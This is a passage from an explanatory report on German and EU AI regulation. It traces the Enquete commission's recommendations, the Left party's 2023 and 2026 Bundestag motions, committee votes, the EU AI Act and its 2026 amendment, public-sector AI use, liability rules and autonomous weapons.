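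There is little evidence that works councils were holding companies back from adopting AI. The work group reported that only 6 percent of German companies used AI in 2020 and 22 percent were testing or planning it. In an economics ministry study that the commission cited, three quarters of companies said AI was not relevant to them. A company that sees no use for AI has no reason to ask its works council for consent. This argument is weaker now that AI is more widespread, and delays matter more than they did in 2020.

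Both sides also assume that there is something to negotiate. The German Trade Union Confederation's branch in North Rhine-Westphalia (DGB NRW, 2026) thinks AI could make work more humane, but warns that companies often have to buy it off the shelf as a cloud service. A works council can then negotiate over how managers use the results, but hardly over the design.

### What has become law

Within a year, works councils gained some of what the commission had recommended. The SPD parliamentary group said that the Works Council Modernisation Act, which took effect in June 2021, took up the commission's first recommendations. A works council that has to assess AI no longer has to prove that it needs an outside expert, because the law now treats one as necessary. Employers must inform the council when they plan to use AI in work processes, and the council's rights over guidelines for selecting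 staff also apply when AI draws up the guidelines. Councils may also meet by video, as the commission's majority had proposed. But lawmakers did not give works councils a general right of consent to AI or to the workload it causes.

Whistleblowers have had legal protection since July 2023, when Germany implemented a 2019 EU directive. This met one of Schröder's two unmet demands, at least in part, without the commission's help. The other demand did not become law. The government planned a state-funded training leave but dropped it from its 2023 training law. A special law on employee data reached the stage of a ministry draft in October 2024, but the governing coalition collapsed the following month.

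The EU AI Act of 2024 prohibits emotion recognition at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. This is most of what the Left wanted for employees, though not the complete ban it had sought. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation when certain high-risk systems, including recruitment software, contribute to a decision. It does not include the general right to human review of partly automated decisions that the Left had proposed.

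In 2024, the EU adopted a directive that makes it easier for platform workers to prove that they are employees and requires a human to decide on dismissals. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to turn it into national law. It covers only platform work performed in the EU, which leaves out many of the people who prepare data for AI companies. According to a Bundestag document, the former data worker Joan Kinyua told a committee hearing in April 2026 that she had done such work for eight years, often without a contract or health insurance. She said she had earned about 250 US dollars a month, with many hours unpaid.

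## Oversight, liability and a ban on autonomous weapons

Employees can turn to a works council, but people whose benefit applications are rejected by a computer depend on public authorities and courts. The commission's majority wanted strict rules for the state's use of AI, and the Left later complained that the government was ignoring them. The majority and the Left disagreed more about private companies, especially about whether an authority should examine risky products before they go on sale.

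### Special duties only for high-risk uses

In the passages that Schröder and Röspel reproduce, the majority warned against placing AI under general suspicion. It wanted lawmakers to impose special duties only on high-risk uses, and transparency requirements would depend on the harm a system could do in a particular use. A program that recommends music and one that looks for tumours may work in much the same way, but only the medical program would face special duties. The majority also pointed out that data protection, anti-discrimination and product liability law already applied to AI. For further rules, it wanted a common European Union approach that included certification, approval procedures and voluntary commitments.

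Risk-based rules work only if someone assigns each product the right risk level. A company that classifies its own product has a reason to choose a low level, and its customers can rarely check the classification. The SPD proposed an inspection body for algorithms, but the commission could not agree on one.

The majority asked more of public authorities because authorities exercise power over citizens. They would have to classify the risk of every machine-learning system. For high-risk systems, they would also have to disclose what data the system used and how good the data was. The members wanted authorities to prevent their systems from discriminating and to involve the public whenever a system might affect basic rights.

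### Decisions that courts must be able to review

The majority drew its strictest conclusion from Article 19 of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, which guarantees that people can challenge acts of the state in court.

Some administrative decisions leave officials no choice, such as granting a payment to an applicant who meets the conditions. Others involve discretion, such as whether to close a restaurant with hygiene problems or give the owner another month. A court reviewing a discretionary decision examines how the official weighed the case, so it must know the main reasons. The majority found that learning systems, unlike older expert systems with fixed rules, did not show the main reasons for their results. As long as they remained a black box, authorities could not use them for discretionary decisions. An authority could fully automate a decision only if a statute expressly allowed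 this and the law prescribed the result.

Today's language models can write a fluent justification for almost any decision, but it may not reflect how the model reached its result. An official's stated reasons may not be the real ones either, but a court can question the official.

The majority saw a gap in the law where software only makes a recommendation and an official decides. The members thought the need for a law depended on how often officials simply followed the recommendation, because if they nearly always did, the software was in effect making the decision. The members asked for research because nobody knew how often officials did this.

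### What Sitte's motion demanded

In 2020 Sitte called in general terms for access to algorithms and political control of AI. The motion she and her colleagues introduced in June 2023 was much more specific. The EU's institutions were then negotiating the final text of the AI Act, and Article 23 of the Basic Law requires the government to take account of the Bundestag's position in such negotiations. If the motion had passed, it could have influenced Germany's negotiating position.

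The motion accepted the Act's basic division by risk but would have made the rules much stricter. It would have required a supervisory authority to check every high-risk system before it went on sale. The motion treated foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT, like high-risk systems, so they would have needed the same check. Its signatories argued that Bundestag hearings had shown that providers of generative AI had the greatest technical means to comply.

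They also wanted to ban several uses of AI outright. Besides emotion recognition, these included identifying or categorising people in public by their faces or other bodily features, predicting crimes, grading schoolchildren or assessing their behaviour, and influencing elections without voters noticing.

Other demands dealt with loopholes that providers might use to avoid the rules. Tests under real conditions would need a time limit. The Act's exemption for research would end once a system became available to the general public. Anyone who published AI-generated content would have to label it clearly. The signatories also wanted researchers, civil society and under-represented groups to have a binding say in technical standards, which settle many details that the law leaves open.

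On copyright, the motion addressed text and data mining, which Sitte had warned about in 2018. German law lets companies mine works automatically unless the rights holder objects in machine-readable form. The Left wanted a uniform and practical way for artists and writers to object.

### Loopholes or too much regulation?

The Bundestag debated the AI Act on 13 October 2023, on motions from the CDU/CSU and the AfD. Sitte complained that the draft gave large technology companies loopholes to restrict fundamental rights, which she called completely unacceptable. According to the Bundestag's summary, *Debatte über die Europäische KI-Verordnung* (2023), she added that ChatGPT had given false and misleading answers about the state elections in Hesse and Bavaria. She considered this a danger to democracy.

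Ronja Kemmer of the CDU/CSU worried that the Act would go too far. She said that well-known AI companies had threatened to leave Europe if it did, and that start-ups had no large legal departments to handle the paperwork. Her group wanted documentation duties for foundation models to apply only to very large developers. Both sides thought the largest companies could bear the burden, but the Left's motion made no exception for small European developers.

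The committee on digital affairs discussed the Left's motion on 8 November. According to the Bundestag's *Protokollauszug der 48. Sitzung* (2023), an extract from the minutes, Sitte said the government represented the internal market very well in Brussels, but basic rights, democracy and the environment less so. She was most concerned about retrospective facial recognition, in which police search existing recordings for a face. She thought it would make blanket surveillance of public space possible, contrary to the governing parties' coalition agreement.

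The SPD supported the demands on labelling, understandable explanations, training and participation in standards. But it thought Germany could not design a supervisory authority before the Act was final, and that the copyright demand did not go far enough. The Greens largely agreed with the Left on facial and emotion recognition. They opposed classifying all foundation models as high-risk and said the motion went too far on this central question.

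The FDP's Maximilian Funke-Kaiser called the motion the epitome of hostility to technology. He expected it to drive the development of foundation models out of Europe and accused the Left of wanting to regulate AI research centres more heavily. The accusation was exaggerated, because the motion restricted the research exemption only for systems that left the research institutions. The AfD feared prohibitive costs for small companies and opposed a new authority.

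Kemmer raised the strongest objection. The Act grades risk by use, but the same foundation model may summarise a football report or help to select job applicants, so she wanted regulators to judge the application rather than the model. One answer is that a fault in a widely used model can reappear in thousands of applications whose makers cannot inspect or repair the model, though neither the motion nor Sitte's remarks in committee stated this explicitly. Such faults justify duties for the model's developer, but not necessarily the same ones that apply to recruitment software.

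Kemmer's other example was a health project in southern Germany that used emotion recognition with autistic children. The motion allowed no exceptions, so it would have banned the project.

According to the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales* (2023), the SPD, CDU/CSU, Greens, FDP and AfD voted to recommend rejecting the motion, and only the Left voted against the recommendation. The legal affairs committee split the same way on the same day. The SPD and the Greens agreed with more of the motion than their votes suggest, but governing parties in the Bundestag rarely support opposition motions.

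The final Act went some way towards the Left's demands:

| Demand in the 2023 motion | EU AI Act as adopted in 2024 |
|---|---|
| An authority checks high-risk systems before sale | Most providers check their own systems; outside bodies examine some |
| Foundation models count as high-risk | Separate duties, stricter for the most capable models |
| Clear labels on AI-generated content | Duties for deepfakes and some texts, with exceptions |
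| No biometric identification in public | Police may use it live only in certain cases, and on recordings under conditions |
| No crime prediction | A ban only on predicting a person's offences solely from profiling or personality |
| No AI that grades schoolchildren | Legal, with high-risk duties |
| Time limits for tests under real conditions | Six months, with a possible extension |

### Who is responsible when AI causes harm?

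The motion also asked for a rule assigning responsibility for complying with the Act to either a system's provider or its deployer, the organisation that uses it. This assignment would be binding and could not be changed. In committee, Sitte asked the government when responsibility for a general-purpose system such as ChatGPT passed from the provider to the user.

For example, a job centre might buy a chatbot from a software company that built it on an American model. If the chatbot wrongly tells people they have no right to a benefit, the job centre can blame the software company, which can blame the maker of the model. With a fixed rule, claimants and regulators would at least know whom to approach first.

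But a fixed rule can also put the duty on the wrong party. If the job centre retrains the chatbot on its own files, the provider can hardly be responsible for the result. The EU's more flexible rules give providers and deployers separate duties, but a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties.

This demand concerned compliance with the Act, not compensation for people harmed. The commission's majority had noted that product liability law already covered products with learning components. In 2024 the EU revised its product liability rules to include software explicitly, for products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. The European Commission had proposed a separate directive to make it easier to prove that an AI system caused harm, but withdrew it in 2025. The reform therefore does little for someone who loses money because of a wrong decision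 but suffers no injury or property damage.

### AI in federal agencies

The Left used written questions to find out where the government itself used AI. In a Bundestag document of May 2023, it counted more than 80 applications in federal ministries and agencies, based on its question of January 2022. A year later the figure was more than 100, according to a Bundestag document of July 2024. A later Bundestag document gives a figure of more than 200, based on the group's question of January 2024.

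Government officials at first restricted an entire answer to official use. They released a shortened version only after the group that asked for it inquired again. The Bundestag published a follow-up question about why they had restricted the answer.

The 2023 motion cited the government's answers as evidence that it was using AI extensively without applying the commission's recommendations for the public sector. The numbers alone do not prove this, since some of the growth may come from more complete counting and many of the applications may be harmless. A better test is whether agencies classified the risks of their systems, as the majority had wanted. In their 2026 motion, Lemke and colleagues wrote that the government had consistently rated its applications, including chatbots, as low or minimal risk, and that some had no rating. They argued that the AI Act put chatbots in a higher class.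 The Act does require providers to ensure people know they are talking to a machine, a duty the commission had also recommended.

The Left wanted qualified staff to assess all federal AI systems with one standard model. An independent body would then review each year whether the systems were necessary, efficient and sustainable. The Left also wanted a public register of the systems, which the Greens told the committee they had long supported.

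### Lethal autonomous weapons

A lethal autonomous weapon system usually means a weapon that, once a person has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The word "autonomous" is ambiguous because a machine can do some things by itself and not others. A Bundestag paper on such weapons treats autonomy in movement, target recognition, information gathering and cooperation separately. A drone that finds its own way to an area but waits for a soldier's order to fire is autonomous only in its movement.

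The commission's project group on the state agreed that autonomous weapons should be subject to international *Ächtung*, a word that can mean anything from moral condemnation to a legal prohibition. Its members disagreed about whether negotiations should aim for a ban. They also said that the lack of a generally accepted definition had made their work harder.

The Left wanted a ban on autonomous weapons and also opposed armed drones under human remote control. Ver.di wanted a ban too, and Schröder marked its demand as met. That was too generous, since the one point the members left open was whether to seek a ban. The consensus also added little to existing policy, because the CDU/CSU and the SPD had already promised in their 2018 coalition agreement to work for a worldwide *Ächtung* of weapons beyond human control.

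A ban that defines autonomous weapons narrowly may exclude every weapon that an army wants to buy. In a written question published by the Deutscher Bundestag, members of parliament disputed the government's distinction between fully and partly autonomous weapons. They could not see how to apply it to any specific weapon. They considered the question of when a weapon is no longer under any human control philosophical rather than technical, and thought such wording did more harm than good to efforts to outlaw the weapons.

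The Left continued to ask about military AI after Sitte's departure. In *Einsatz von KI-gestützten Zielsystemen im militärischen Kontext und völkerrechtliche Implikationen*, a written question on AI-supported targeting and international law, Vogtschmidt, Becker and colleagues (2025) cited "Lavender", a system that the Israeli army used in the Gaza war. According to press investigations, Lavender marked people as suspected militants, and officers then approved the strikes. A ban on fully autonomous weapons would not cover such a system. But if officers approve almost everything the software suggests, their independence is in doubt, like that of the officials the commission wanted to study.

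International talks on autonomous weapons take place under the United Nations convention on certain conventional weapons, where states decide by consensus, so a single objection can prevent an agreement. The talks had not produced a ban by the spring of 2026. The Bundestag's *Nationale und internationale Regulierung bei dem Einsatz von KI-Technologie* (2026) contains the government's answer of 1 April to a question from the AfD. Introducing their question, the AfD members said government experts were still negotiating over a definition and whether strict prohibitions were necessary. The experts' mandate ran until a review conference in November 2026.

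The EU AI Act does not help here, because it exempts systems for purely military purposes.

### The Left's 2026 motion and the delay of the AI Act

Sitte had been out of parliament for a year when Sonja Lemke, Clara Bünger and other members of the Left introduced their motion in March 2026. They called the AI Act a step in the right direction that fell far short of what was needed. Their most urgent concern was the "AI omnibus", a European Commission proposal to amend the Act. Among other things, it would postpone the duties for high-risk systems and extend relief for small companies to firms with up to 749 employees.

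Lemke and colleagues replied that a system's risk does not depend on the size of the company that makes it, and that nobody can postpone the dangers of systems already in use. They objected in particular to letting companies exempt their own systems from the high-risk rules without publishing the decision, which they said would make supervision practically impossible.

In some respects the motion went beyond the one from 2023. It demanded that AI companies obtain permission and pay before training generative AI on protected works, whereas the earlier motion had called for a workable way for artists to object. Providers would be liable for working conditions along their data supply chain. Employers would be barred from using AI to monitor staff or to assign tasks according to a person's behaviour. The Left also wanted more staff for the Federal Network Agency, which supervises the Act in Germany,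 and as few new data centres as possible.

Lemke and colleagues repeated the commission majority's 2020 argument that courts can review discretionary decisions only if the reasons for them are traceable. They did so because a government-appointed commission on the welfare state had recently proposed using AI for such decisions. To show what can go wrong, they cited the Netherlands, where authorities had unlawfully reclaimed benefits from people whose names did not seem Dutch.

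The committee on digital affairs recommended rejecting the motion on 10 June 2026. The CDU/CSU, SPD and AfD voted against it, while the Greens and the Left supported it, according to the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026). The CDU/CSU thanked the government for its work on the omnibus. The SPD thought that a pending bill already met the motion's main aims and that developments in Brussels had made the motion obsolete. The Greens thought the motion focused heavily on risks, but considered the risks real.

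The Greens had voted against Sitte's motion in 2023, when they were in government. They were now in opposition, which probably explains much of the change. The new motion also left out the demand they had objected to most, that all foundation models count as high-risk.

The Left abstained in committee on the German law implementing the AI Act, according to a Bundestag report of June 2026. The CDU/CSU and the SPD carried the bill against the votes of the AfD and the Greens.

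The EU amendment took effect on 27 July 2026. It postponed the high-risk duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for some systems, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for others. Supporters of the delay pointed out that the technical standards companies need to show compliance were late. But until the new dates, people affected by these systems must rely on older laws and the parts of the Act already in force.

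The amendment also made the Act stricter in one respect, by banning AI apps that create sexualised images of real people without their consent. The Left's motion had called for protection against this form of abuse. The ban applies from 2 December 2026.
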